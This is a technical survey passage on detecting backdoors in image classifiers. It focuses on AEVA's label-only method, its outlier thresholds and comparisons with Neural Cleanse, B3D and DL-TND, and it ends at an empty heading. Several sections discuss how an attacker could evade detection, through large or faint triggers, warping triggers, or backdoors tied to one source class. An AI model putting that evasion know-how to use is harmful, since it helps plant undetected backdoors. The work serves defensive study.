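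Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse linear classifiers for two classes with a fixed share of poisoned data, 5% in their experiments. The learned weights are then, on average, a mixture of the ordinary class signal and the trigger. The proportions depend on α, the strength with which the attacker adds the trigger during training. For squared error, the weight along the trigger is approximately

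Aα/(B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that do not depend on α. If all three were 1, the weight would be 0.5 at α = 1 but only 0.24 at α = 4. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, so the model needs little weight on it. An attacker who also uses a strong trigger after deployment may therefore succeed against a model whose weights are not very concentrated. Since pixel values have a limited range, making a trigger stronger in this sense soon means making it larger.

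*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one sufficiently strong poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The example points in a random direction, so its effect is spread over all the input features. Backdoors therefore concentrate perturbations in a few pixels only with certain triggers and enough poisoning.

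*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) gives some independent theoretical support. It proves a lower bound on the fraction of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies along the trigger in a linear classifier, and concludes that the perturbation and the trigger are very similar. The bound can never exceed about 0.38, which is far more than the 0.02 or so typical of a random direction in a 32 × 32 colour image, but still allows an angle of 67° between the perturbation and the trigger.

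### The kernel case

The second lemma is meant to bring the argument closer to deep networks. Research on the "neural tangent kernel" has shown that an infinitely wide network behaves like a form of kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between the input and the training examples. Guo and colleagues therefore study a kernel model. It weights each training example xᵢ by exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which shrinks as xᵢ gets farther from the input x. The score for a class is the share of the total weight on examples with that label.

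When there are many backdoor examples, they dominate the gradient, and the perturbation moves an image towards them. They all have the same value δⱼ at a masked pixel j, so the perturbation changes that pixel from its original value zⱼ to δⱼ, in effect redrawing the trigger. At other pixels, the backdoor examples differ as ordinary images do, so their contributions to the perturbation point in different directions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the expected perturbation outside the mask goes to zero as the number of backdoor examples goes to infinity. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and that all classes have the same number of clean examples.

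This is weaker than the linear result because positive and negative changes can cancel in an expectation. If a pixel goes up by 0.3 in half the images and down by 0.3 in the rest, its average change is zero even though the perturbation alters it in every image.

The proof includes a case where the lemma holds exactly but most of the perturbation is outside the mask. When γ is large, only very similar examples count, and Guo and colleagues argue that the pixels outside the mask mostly keep their values. When γ is small, which they consider rare, each of these pixels changes to its average value over the dataset. Suppose γ is small, pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the trigger is a white 4 × 4 square on a 32 × 32 image. The 16 masked pixels change by 0.5 on average, for a total of 8. The other 1,008 change by 0.25 on average, for a total of 252. The mask therefore contains only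 about 3% of the perturbation.

Taking the number of backdoor examples to infinity causes the same problem as before, because they would outweigh the clean examples for every input and the model would assign even clean images to the target. The proof also applies only loosely to deep networks. Its model takes a weighted average of labels, whereas the neural tangent kernel results concern kernel least squares, and real networks have finite width. Guo and colleagues don't claim a closer link, and offer the lemma as an aid to understanding.

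### Evidence from deep networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-44, a 44-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger. The attack success rate was 99.87%. They computed perturbations towards the infected label and towards uninfected ones, then divided the absolute values by their total so that each map summed to 1. The map for the infected label had a few tall spikes, unlike the map for an uninfected label. They call this the adversarial singularity phenomenon.

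They then drew 1,000 of these normalised perturbations and recorded the largest value in each, the adversarial peak. The peaks for infected labels reached much higher values, but about 47% of them fell within the range for uninfected labels. Guo and colleagues attribute the overlap to images that are easy to push across a class boundary without the backdoor. Because of the overlap, one image is not enough to decide whether a label is infected, so AEVA takes the maximum over several images.

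These measurements come from one model and use exact gradients. Guo and colleagues also show spikes for four kinds of attack on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, but every model pictured is one that AEVA had identified correctly. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* criticizes them for testing only ResNets and DenseNets, two related families.

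Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, added noise to images and measured how sensitive a CIFAR-10 ResNet's class scores were to each pixel. In a model with a 3 × 3 trigger in the lower right corner, the scores were most sensitive to the trigger's pixels. A perturbation that follows the gradient will change those pixels most, so this is probably the best outside support for AEVA.

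Mu and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, and measured how models classified the resulting adversarial examples. For a clean CIFAR-10 model, the examples were spread evenly over the other nine classes, at about 11% each. For backdoored models, at least 40% were classified as the backdoor's target label. The network's internal features for these examples also resembled those for triggered images, a finding that *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) repeats.

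The pattern is much weaker in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information between them. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted attacks on backdoored transformers trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). With a blended trigger, only 0.2% of adversarial examples reached the target class. With small visible patch triggers, around 5% did at higher poisoning rates, but similar shares reached other classes. The attacks moved the network's internal activations in the same direction as the trigger for two nearly invisible triggers, one of them a warp, but not for visible patch triggers. On CIFAR-10, the results were closer to the earlier ones.

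These results don't refute AEVA, because Karayalçin and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at 8/255, so their attacks couldn't produce a solid patch even if the model would have responded to one. AEVA has no such cap, and it targets a chosen class. But the results suggest that the link between backdoors and adversarial perturbations depends on the architecture, the number of classes and the kind of perturbation, so it would be risky to assume that AEVA works on transformers without testing it on them.

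### Large and faint triggers

A large mask can keep any one pixel from standing out, even if the whole perturbation lies inside it. In the linear limit, a solid trigger's pixels share the perturbation equally. On a 64 × 64 image, each pixel of a 4 × 4 trigger would get 6.25% of the perturbation, and each pixel of a 14 × 14 trigger would get 0.5%. If the trigger covered the whole image, each pixel would get 0.02%, the same as in a perturbation spread evenly over the image. AEVA measures the peak, so it should get worse as triggers grow, and Guo and colleagues report that it fails on large ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*. They find that local perturbations activate patch backdoors, while blended backdoors respond to perturbations of the whole image.

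Guo and colleagues reply that large triggers are impractical for the attacker. A solid one is easy to see. They argue that a faint one makes the model fragile, because if a slight tint can change the label of every image, then every image must be close to a class boundary, and random noise should push many of them across.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-44 models. The triggers were random watermarks blended in at 10% strength, and the noise was uniform with magnitude 0.025 on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Averaged over ten target labels, the models misclassified these shares of clean images after the noise:

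| Watermark trigger | Clean images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.2% |
| 2 × 2 | 0.24% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.41% |
| 16 × 16 | 6.42% |
| Whole image | 67.8% |

The argument doesn't explain the result for the full-image watermark. An input can be close to a boundary and still withstand noise, because noise rarely points towards the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier can withstand random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, that factor is about 55. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) concludes that such a classifier can be robust to noise even for points very close to the boundary. The fragility that Guo and colleagues measured is therefore more likely to come from the networks' non-linear behaviour.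 Erichson and colleagues found that noise pulls predictions towards the target class in backdoored networks, and showed that a linear approximation can't account for this.

The reply also does not address triggers between small patches and full-image watermarks in size. A 16 × 16 trigger covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, yet noise made the model misclassify only 6.42% of clean images. An attacker might well accept that rate in return for a much flatter perturbation. The reply does not address warping triggers either. These can affect the whole image without adding a watermark, and the noise test did not include them.

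For full-image watermarks, though, the test is useful on its own. An inspector with label-only access can add faint noise to clean images and count how many labels change, using two queries per image.

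## Running the extreme-value test with labels only

AEVA scores each label by how sharply adversarial perturbations towards it concentrate in a few pixels, and flags any label whose score is far above the others.

To score a label t, the inspector takes these steps:

1. Take a clean image from another class, the source class, and blend it with a clean image of class t until the model is about to switch its answer to t.
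2. Nudge the blend at random many times, and estimate the gradient from whether the model answers t each time.
3. Follow the gradient, estimating it again along the way, to get a small perturbation that makes the model classify the source image as t.
4. Scale the perturbation so that its absolute values sum to 1, and record the largest value, the adversarial peak.
5. Repeat this for all images of the source class and keep the largest peak. This is the global adversarial peak, or GAP, for that source class.
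6. Repeat for every other source class and add up the GAPs.

The total is the label's score. With 40 images per class, a ten-class model requires 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 perturbations. An outlier rule then compares the ten scores.

### Moving an image to the boundary

With labels alone, small changes to an image are informative only near the boundary where the answer changes, so AEVA starts by moving the image there. If the image x shows a frog and t is "truck", AEVA mixes x with a picture of a truck, x_t:

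(1 − α) · x + α · x_t

At α = 0 the model outputs "frog", and at α = 1 it outputs "truck". A binary search finds a point in between where the label changes. The inspector first tries α = 0.5. If the label is "truck", the change lies between 0 and 0.5, so the next try is 0.25. Each query halves the interval, and ten queries narrow it to about 0.001.

This technique comes from *HopSkipJumpAttack*, in which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced an attack that fools classifiers using labels alone. They recommend a much finer search. When the attack measures Euclidean distance, they stop once the interval is smaller than 1/d^1.5, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, that takes 18 halvings.

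The search has to be this fine because random nudges run mostly parallel to the boundary. With 3,072 inputs, a nudge of length 0.01 typically moves the image only about 0.0002 toward or away from the boundary. If the image is much farther than that from the boundary, the model gives nearly every nudged copy the same label.

### Estimating a gradient from yes-or-no answers

Once the image x is at the boundary, the inspector draws N random directions u₁ to u_N, moves the image a small distance δ along each, and queries the model. The estimated gradient is

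(1/N) · Σ S(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

where S is +1 if the model answers t and −1 if it gives any other answer. The formula adds the directions that lead to t and subtracts those that lead away from it. Changes to pixels that have no effect on the answer appear with both signs and tend to cancel. B3D's gradient formulas work in much the same way, but they weight each random draw by its loss instead of by a yes-or-no answer.

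*HopSkipJumpAttack* proves that, for a point exactly on the boundary, the average estimate aligns with the true gradient as δ shrinks to zero. Guo and colleagues set δ to 0.01. The estimate doesn't give the gradient's length, but AEVA doesn't need it.

In practice the image is always slightly to one side of the boundary, so one answer is more common than the other. This makes the estimate noisier, because directions that have nothing to do with the boundary no longer cancel so well. The remedy is to subtract the average answer, S̄, from each answer:

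(1/N) · Σ (S(x + δuᵢ) − S̄) · uᵢ

Suppose an image has two pixels and only the first affects the answer. The image is just inside class t, so nudges to the second pixel leave the answer at t. Four nudges give an average answer of 0.5:

| Nudge | Answer | Original weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | t | +1 | +0.5 |
| (0, 1) | t | +1 | +0.5 |
| (0, 1) | t | +1 | +0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | other | −1 | −1.5 |

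The original formula gives (0.5, 0.5), as if both pixels mattered equally. The corrected one gives (0.5, 0.25), which halves the error. If all four answers had been t, the original formula would have returned the average of four random directions, which is noise, while the corrected one would have returned zero.

The correction doesn't always help, because S̄ is itself an estimate. A theorem in *HopSkipJumpAttack* guarantees that it lowers the variance when the average answer is far enough from zero. With 200 nudges, the guarantee holds if the answers split more unevenly than about 107 to 93.

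### How noisy the estimate is

Guo and colleagues estimate the gradient from 200 nudges, which is not many for an image with 3,072 inputs. Even on a perfectly flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about √(2 · 200/(π · 3,072)) ≈ 0.20, an angle of 78°. That cosine is about ten times what a random direction would give, but most of the estimate is still noise. Averaging 25 such estimates at the same point would raise the cosine to about 0.7. A search that takes many steps gets part of this benefit, although the gradient changes as the image moves.

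Noise is a particular problem for AEVA because it can produce the same kind of peaks that the method looks for. A 4 × 4 trigger on a colour image covers 48 inputs. If the true gradient were spread evenly over those 48 and zero elsewhere, each would carry a signal about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single estimate. The largest of 3,072 noise values is usually between three and four standard deviations, so the tallest peak could easily be noise. Averaging 25 estimates would raise the signal to about eight standard deviations of the remaining noise, making the trigger obvious. The peaks that AEVA finds therefore depend on the number of queries as well as on the model.

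The estimate also ignores some of what the model returns. S records only whether the answer was t, so "frog" and "ship" count the same. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, show that using the full labels can reduce the number of queries needed to find a working trigger when the inspector knows that the model is one of a fixed list. They construct two lists of 24 models in which every candidate trigger has the same success rates. With full labels, the best strategy needs at most 4 queries for one list and 7 for the other. If the inspector learns only whether the answer was the target, both need 23. These lists are artificial, and AEVA doesn't try to recover a trigger, so the result doesn't show that AEVA could save as many queries. But it suggests that a better label-only method might use the other labels.

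### From perturbations to a score

After estimating the gradient, *HopSkipJumpAttack* takes a step along it, halving the step until the model outputs t. It then does another binary search back towards the original image and repeats the process. The blend began as part frog and part truck, and the repeated searches gradually remove the truck, leaving a small change to the frog picture that still makes the model output "truck". Guo and colleagues refer to this algorithm for the details and add the division by the L1 norm.

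Scaling the finished perturbation to sum to 1 makes its peak a measure of how concentrated the change is, regardless of its total size. A peak of 0.05 means that one entry holds 5% of the total change.

The code page for *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis* (2022) gives sample output for a CIFAR-10 model with a 4 × 4 trigger. The infected label scores 0.145, the other nine score between 0.053 and 0.093, and the outlier rule flags only the infected one. In a second model, with scattered trigger pixels instead of a solid square, the infected label scores 0.364 and the others between 0.163 and 0.207. The clean labels in the second model score higher than the infected label in the first, so an inspector can't use the same cut-off score for every model.

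Adding the GAPs prevents one unusual source class from deciding the result. If cats are easy to turn into dogs, one term in the score for "dog" goes up, but the other eight do not. An attacker could exploit this with a backdoor that affects only one source class. In the first sample model, the infected label's score is about 0.078 above the median. If only one of the nine source classes contributed its share of that excess, the label's score would be about 0.076, and two clean labels would score higher. AEVA would then probably miss the backdoor. The attacks that Guo and colleagues tested work on images from any class.

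Several triggers for the same label cause a different problem, because the perturbation can divide between them and produce several lower peaks. Guo and colleagues trained Tiny ImageNet models with multiple 4 × 4 triggers for one label. AEVA identified 81.7% of the models with two triggers and 48.3% of those with three. When they replaced the peak with the sum of the five largest values, these rates rose to 93.3% and 88.3%, and they report no loss of accuracy on clean labels. An inspector who doesn't know how many triggers to expect may do better with the sum.

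### Why AEVA takes a maximum

The name "extreme-value analysis" refers to the maximum over images. Let T be the highest peak for any clean label. Given the 47% overlap in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, an inspector who tested one image and looked for a peak above T would miss the backdoor almost half the time. With k images, the largest peak stays below T only if all k peaks do. If the images are independent, this happens with probability 0.47^k, or about 1% for six images.

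(In their introduction, Guo and colleagues put the chance that a single infected peak exceeds every clean one at "around 60%". The 47% figure implies 53%. The difference hardly matters here, since six images would miss 0.4% of the time at 60%.)

A maximum over more images also raises the scores of clean labels. T is only the highest peak in one sample, so a new clean peak will sometimes exceed it. If the sample held 1,000 clean peaks, the chance for the next one would be 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At that rate, the two kinds of error change as follows:

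| Images | Infected label stays below T | Clean label exceeds T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 40 | practically 0% | 3.9% |

A ten-class model with one infected label has nine clean labels that could cause a false alarm. With 40 images for each label, the chance that at least one clean label exceeds T is about 30%. Guo and colleagues say that T can be set higher to be safe, though this requires more images.

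AEVA's final verdict does not use T. It compares the labels of one model with each other, and every label gets the same number of images, so the maxima of clean labels rise together. The infected label still stands out if its distribution of peaks has a longer tail, as it did in the model that Guo and colleagues measured. The calculation with 0.47^k is best read as an explanation of why a maximum is useful, not as an estimate of AEVA's error rate.

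The independence assumption is reasonable for randomly chosen images and a single model, but the overlap will differ from model to model. If the share of peaks below T were 10% in half of all backdoored models and 84% in the other half, the average would still be 47%. With six images, the inspector would then miss about 35% of the second half (0.84^6) and almost none of the first, or about 18% of all backdoored models. If a model's perturbations never produce a spike, using more images won't help. The 47% is also based on exact gradients, so it leaves out the noise from working with labels.

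These omissions seem to matter. With 40 images per source class, the formula predicts a miss rate of less than one in a trillion, but AEVA failed on 20 of 240 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The outlier rule, rather than low peaks, may have caused some of those failures.

Despite its name, AEVA uses very little extreme-value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples behave. The CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), uses much more. CLEVER estimates how much an image can change before its label does, which depends on the steepest gradient anywhere near the image. Weng and colleagues compute gradients at many random points around the image, take the maximum of each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard distribution for maxima, to the results. This distribution has an upper limit, and they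 use the fitted limit to estimate the steepest gradient across the whole area, including points they didn't sample.

AEVA keeps the largest peak it finds instead of fitting a distribution. This is simpler and works with few images, but it doesn't estimate how high a clean label's peak would go with more images. CLEVER needs gradients, so it wouldn't work with labels alone.

### Results on 1,440 models

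Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They divided the models evenly among five networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-44, ResNet-56, DenseNet-33 and DenseNet-58) and used four attacks, with 60 backdoored models for each:

- **BadNets** stamps a solid 4 × 4 square on the image.
- **Watermark** blends in a 4 × 4 square at 10% strength.
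- **Label-consistent** is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.
- **Invisible** hides a trigger that is hard for people to see.

All the backdoors worked on more than 96% of triggered images. AEVA classified these shares of models correctly:

| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Watermark | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
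| Invisible | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All backdoored | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

AEVA failed to detect 20, 8 and 8 backdoored models and raised 11, 6 and 2 false alarms. The differences between attacks are mostly too small to interpret. The lowest rate, 86.7%, is 52 out of 60 models, which is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 93%.

In these figures, a backdoored model counts as correct only if AEVA flags the infected label and no other. By the same standard, B3D succeeded on 130 of the 150 backdoored CIFAR-10 models in Dong and colleagues' test, or 86.7%, although it flagged 98% of them. The gap between score access and label-only access may therefore be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The comparison doesn't show that AEVA is the better detector, because the two groups used different networks and triggers.

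AEVA raised fewer false alarms on datasets with more classes, even though each extra class is another chance for a stray outlier. This may be because each label's score is a sum of GAPs, with 9 terms for CIFAR-10 and 199 for Tiny ImageNet. An infected label gains from every source class, so its lead grows in proportion to the number of terms, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number.

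Guo and colleagues chose the outlier threshold using a separate set of models labelled as backdoored or clean. An inspector with a single unfamiliar model would have to trust that threshold.

### Comparison with white-box methods

Guo and colleagues found no earlier detector that worked with labels alone, so they compared AEVA with two white-box methods on the same models. One was Neural Cleanse. The other was DL-TND, from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It computes one perturbation for each image and another that works on all images together, and checks whether both excite the same features inside the network. These are the ranges of AUROC over the four attacks:

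| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND | AEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.961–0.983 | 0.992–1 | 0.930–0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.961–0.989 | 0.999–1 | 0.973–0.992 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.956–0.983 | 0.999–1 | 0.983–0.999 |

Guo and colleagues call AEVA's performance comparable to that of the white-box methods, which is fair for Neural Cleanse but not for DL-TND. Neural Cleanse beat AEVA against three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 but against none on Tiny ImageNet. DL-TND beat AEVA in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, so an inspector with access to these models' weights would have had good reason to use them.

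Both white-box methods have scored lower in other studies, so the ranking may not hold for other models. In *Model X-ray* (2024), which presents a later label-only detector, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.881 for BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.976 in Guo and colleagues' test. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) reports only 0.79 and 0.78 for DL-TND on two datasets. Near-perfect scores on one group's models evidently don't reliably predict performance on another's, though neither result measures AEVA directly.

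### Tests by other groups

Few other researchers have published tests of AEVA. *SATBA* (2023), which presents a new attack, used the released code on CIFAR-10 models and found that some established attacks exceeded the detection threshold while the new one stayed well below it. Popovic and colleagues found AEVA close to random against warping triggers and less accurate than their own detector, DeBackdoor, on models from a public competition. Both groups had an interest in AEVA doing badly, but the reasoning behind AEVA gives little cause to expect success against warping triggers, so that failure is easy to believe.

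Results from other backdoor defences are another reason to expect lower accuracy in practice. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on such defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet-1K collection. Selected defences performed substantially worse when Abad and colleagues tested them on harder datasets and against less visible attacks. AEVA was tested only on images up to 64 × 64 pixels. A standard 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, and with the same 200 nudges, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would drop from 0.20 to about 0.03.

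## Turning class scores into a verdict

AEVA and B3D each compute one score per class. To reach a verdict, both apply an outlier rule that flags any class whose score is too far from those of the suspect model's other classes.

### The median absolute deviation

Wang and colleagues used this rule in *Neural Cleanse*, and later detectors adopted it:

1. Find the median of the class scores.
2. Measure each score's distance from the median, ignoring the sign.
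3. Take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
4. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826.
5. Subtract the median from each score and divide by the scaled MAD. The result is the class's anomaly index.
6. Flag every class whose index passes a threshold.

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. Half of a normal distribution's values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. For normal scores, an index of 3 therefore means roughly three standard deviations from the median.

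The code repository for AEVA gives the scores (the summed GAPs) for a CIFAR-10 model with scattered trigger pixels. The infected class is class 0:

| Class | Score | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3643 | 0.1865 | 10.46 |
| 1 | 0.1629 | 0.0149 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 0.1804 | 0.0026 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2070 | 0.0292 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.2004 | 0.0226 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.1634 | 0.0144 | −0.81 |
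| 6 | 0.1776 | 0.0002 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 0.1780 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.1682 | 0.0096 | −0.54 |
| 9 | 0.1745 | 0.0033 | −0.19 |

The median of the ten scores is 0.1778, halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest, 0.1776 and 0.1780. The fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median are 0.0096 and 0.0144, so the MAD is 0.0120 and the scaled MAD is 0.0178. Class 0 lies 0.1865 above the median, and 0.1865/0.0178 is about 10.5. AEVA's threshold is 4, so it flags only class 0.

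The mean and ordinary standard deviation would not work here because the infected score inflates both, leaving class 0 only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. No score in a set of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 4 would never flag anything. The median and the MAD change little when one score is extreme, and they stay useful as long as most classes are clean.

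Whether an outlier is high or low also matters. AEVA flags unusually large scores, because a backdoor makes perturbations more concentrated. B3D and Neural Cleanse flag only classes whose masks are far smaller than the median. In the clean CIFAR-10 model that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged for class 1, the mask for class 7 had an anomaly index of 2.6 because its size, 44.8, was above the median of 35.6. The large mask only means that class 7 was hard to reach, which doesn't indicate a backdoor.

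### Thresholds and the number of classes

A model with more classes gives chance more opportunities to produce an outlier. If clean scores were normal and the inspector knew their true spread, 2.3% of clean classes would lie more than 2 standard deviations out on the suspicious side. The chance that all ten classes of a clean model stay within the limit would be 0.977¹⁰, or 79%, so the rule would wrongly flag 21% of clean ten-class models. The same calculation for other cases gives these false-alarm rates. The last column shows the threshold that would hold the rate at 5%:

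| Classes | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 | Threshold for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 1.3% | 0.03% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 5.6% | 0.14% | 3.04 |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 0.3% | 3.28 |
| 200 | 99% | 24% | 0.6% | 3.47 |

The last column uses a formula from Xiang, Xiong and Li's *UMD* (2023), a white-box detector for attacks with any combination of source and target classes. For N clean scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate β, the threshold is Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. They point out that with any constant threshold, a false alarm becomes almost certain as N grows.

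Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2 regardless of the number of classes. In AEVA's other sample model, which has a solid 4 × 4 trigger, the infected class has an index of 8.4 and the highest-scoring clean class has 2.7, so a threshold of 2 would have flagged both.

### Why the normal assumption is weak

The table is only a rough guide, because real scores may not be normally distributed. When Wang and colleagues tested a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the rule flagged 23 clean classes, not far from the 29 expected under a normal distribution. But it flagged no classes in the clean version of the same model, which would be practically impossible if the mask sizes were normally distributed.

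AEVA's false alarm rates differ from the table in the opposite direction. With a threshold of 4, Guo and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 models, about 145 times the predicted 0.03%. The rate was 2.5% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, against a predicted 0.3%. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.8%, close to the predicted 0.6%.

Part of the reason is probably that ten scores give a poor estimate of the spread. For normal data, the scaled MAD is typically off by about a third with ten scores and by about 8% with 200. If it comes out 40% too small, a clean class 2.4 standard deviations from the median gets an index of 4. The worked example is sensitive in the same way, because its MAD is the average of two quite different distances. Using only one of them would give class 0 an index of 13.1 or 8.7. Class 0 is so far out that the verdict would be the same,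 but the difference could easily decide a borderline case.

The index for small masks also can't exceed the median divided by the scaled MAD, because no mask can be smaller than zero. Dong and colleagues list the masks that the synthetic-image version of B3D found for the clean model mentioned above. Those masks have a median of 39.0 and a scaled MAD of 14.0. With these values, even a mask of size zero would have an index of only 2.8, so a threshold of 3 could never detect a backdoor.

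Dong and colleagues found that the MAD rule performed poorly in some cases, especially with few classes, and attributed this to its assumption of a normal distribution. They added a second rule, which flags any mask smaller than one quarter of the median. In the example, this would catch any mask below 9.7, however widely the other masks varied. They also applied this rule to Neural Cleanse to keep the comparison fair.

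The quarter rule has no statistical derivation, and it can narrowly miss a real backdoor. In the sample output for Neural Cleanse's traffic-sign model, a quarter of the median mask size is 16.117, and the infected class's mask size is 16.118. The MAD rule catches that class easily, with an index of 3.7. The quarter rule also can't prevent false alarms, since it only adds another way to flag a class. In the clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse's mask for class 1 is more than half the median size, but the other masks are so similar in size that its index is 4.3, which exceeds even AEVA's stricter threshold. B3D's mask for the same class has an index of 2.2, but B3D did not flag it, so Dong and colleagues presumably used a threshold above 2.

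Trigger size cannot fall below zero, so Xiang and colleagues use 1 divided by the trigger size, which grows without limit as the trigger shrinks. But this exaggerates harmless differences between small triggers. For the clean model's Neural Cleanse masks, it would raise class 1's index from 4.3 to 7.9.

### Fitting a distribution instead

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) drops the normal assumption. Its detector fits a skewed curve, the Gamma distribution, to the scores and asks how surprising the largest one would be in a clean model. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, use the same approach for a white-box detector that scores each class by the largest lead it can gain over all the others. They set aside the largest score, fit the curve to the rest, and compute

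p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

where r is the largest score, K is the number of classes, and H(r) is the fitted probability that a clean class scores below r. They flag the model if p is below 0.05. The formula allows for the number of classes, and if the fitted curve were right, the false-alarm rate would be 5%.

The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.3%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to having only nine scores to estimate the curve from. Lowering the cut-off to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms in their test, but detection fell from 91.3% to 82.3%.

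With so few scores, the shape of the curve is largely the inspector's choice. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in an AI contest, describes a detector that fits an exponential distribution to all the class scores except the largest and flags the model if p is below 0.08. If an inspector fits an exponential curve starting at zero to the nine clean scores in the AEVA example, the chance that a single clean class would score as high as class 0 is 13%. If the curve starts at the smallest of the nine scores, the chance is about 4 in a million, so the inspector would flag the model only with the second curve. The contest team chose the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones, but an inspector would need a collection of both to check this.

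### Choosing a threshold without known models

AEVA's threshold has the same weakness, since Guo and colleagues chose the value 4 using models they knew to be infected or clean. A threshold chosen on one task may also not suit another. With a threshold of 4, false-alarm rates ranged from 0.8% to 4.6% on the three datasets.

An inspector could control false alarms with clean reference models alone. Suppose the inspector has 19 clean models, trained the same way a clean suspect would have been, and flags the suspect only if its highest index exceeds all of theirs. If the suspect is clean, each of the 20 models is equally likely to have the highest index, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, whatever the shape of the distribution. Wang, Xiang and colleagues mention thresholds of this kind but rule them out for their setting, because a buyer with a clean model for the same task could use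 that model instead.

Without reference models, a detector's real false-alarm rate may be far from the intended one. Xiang and colleagues set Neural Cleanse to a nominal 5%, and it flagged 40% of their clean CIFAR-10 models and 10% of the clean models on each of two other datasets. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried to choose the best threshold for each rival method, but Neural Cleanse still flagged 43% of clean CIFAR-10 models and 70% of clean Tiny ImageNet models. They gave it only ten images per class on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny ImageNet, whereas Dong and colleagues used 1,000 per class on CIFAR-10 and had 16% false alarms. The Tiny ImageNet figure comes from just ten clean models. Even so, an inspector who uses a paper's threshold shouldn't expect the same false-alarm rate.

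### What counts as a correct detection

The published accuracy figures for AEVA and B3D are not directly comparable, because AEVA's require the exact infected label and B3D's count any flag on a backdoored model. Dong and colleagues' detailed results make it possible to recalculate B3D's accuracy by AEVA's rule:

| Dataset | B3D, as published | B3D, exact label required |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 89.0% |
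| GTSRB | 100% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The change is largest for GTSRB, where Neural Cleanse would also drop, from 100% to 71.5%.

Overall accuracy also depends on the share of backdoored models in the test set, which was three quarters in Dong and colleagues' tests and half in Guo and colleagues'. A detector that flagged every model would score 75% in the first case, if any flag on a backdoored model counted as correct, but only 50% in the second, even if it always named the right label. Comparing detection rates and false-alarm rates separately is therefore better than comparing overall accuracy.

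### How much a flag should change the inspector's mind

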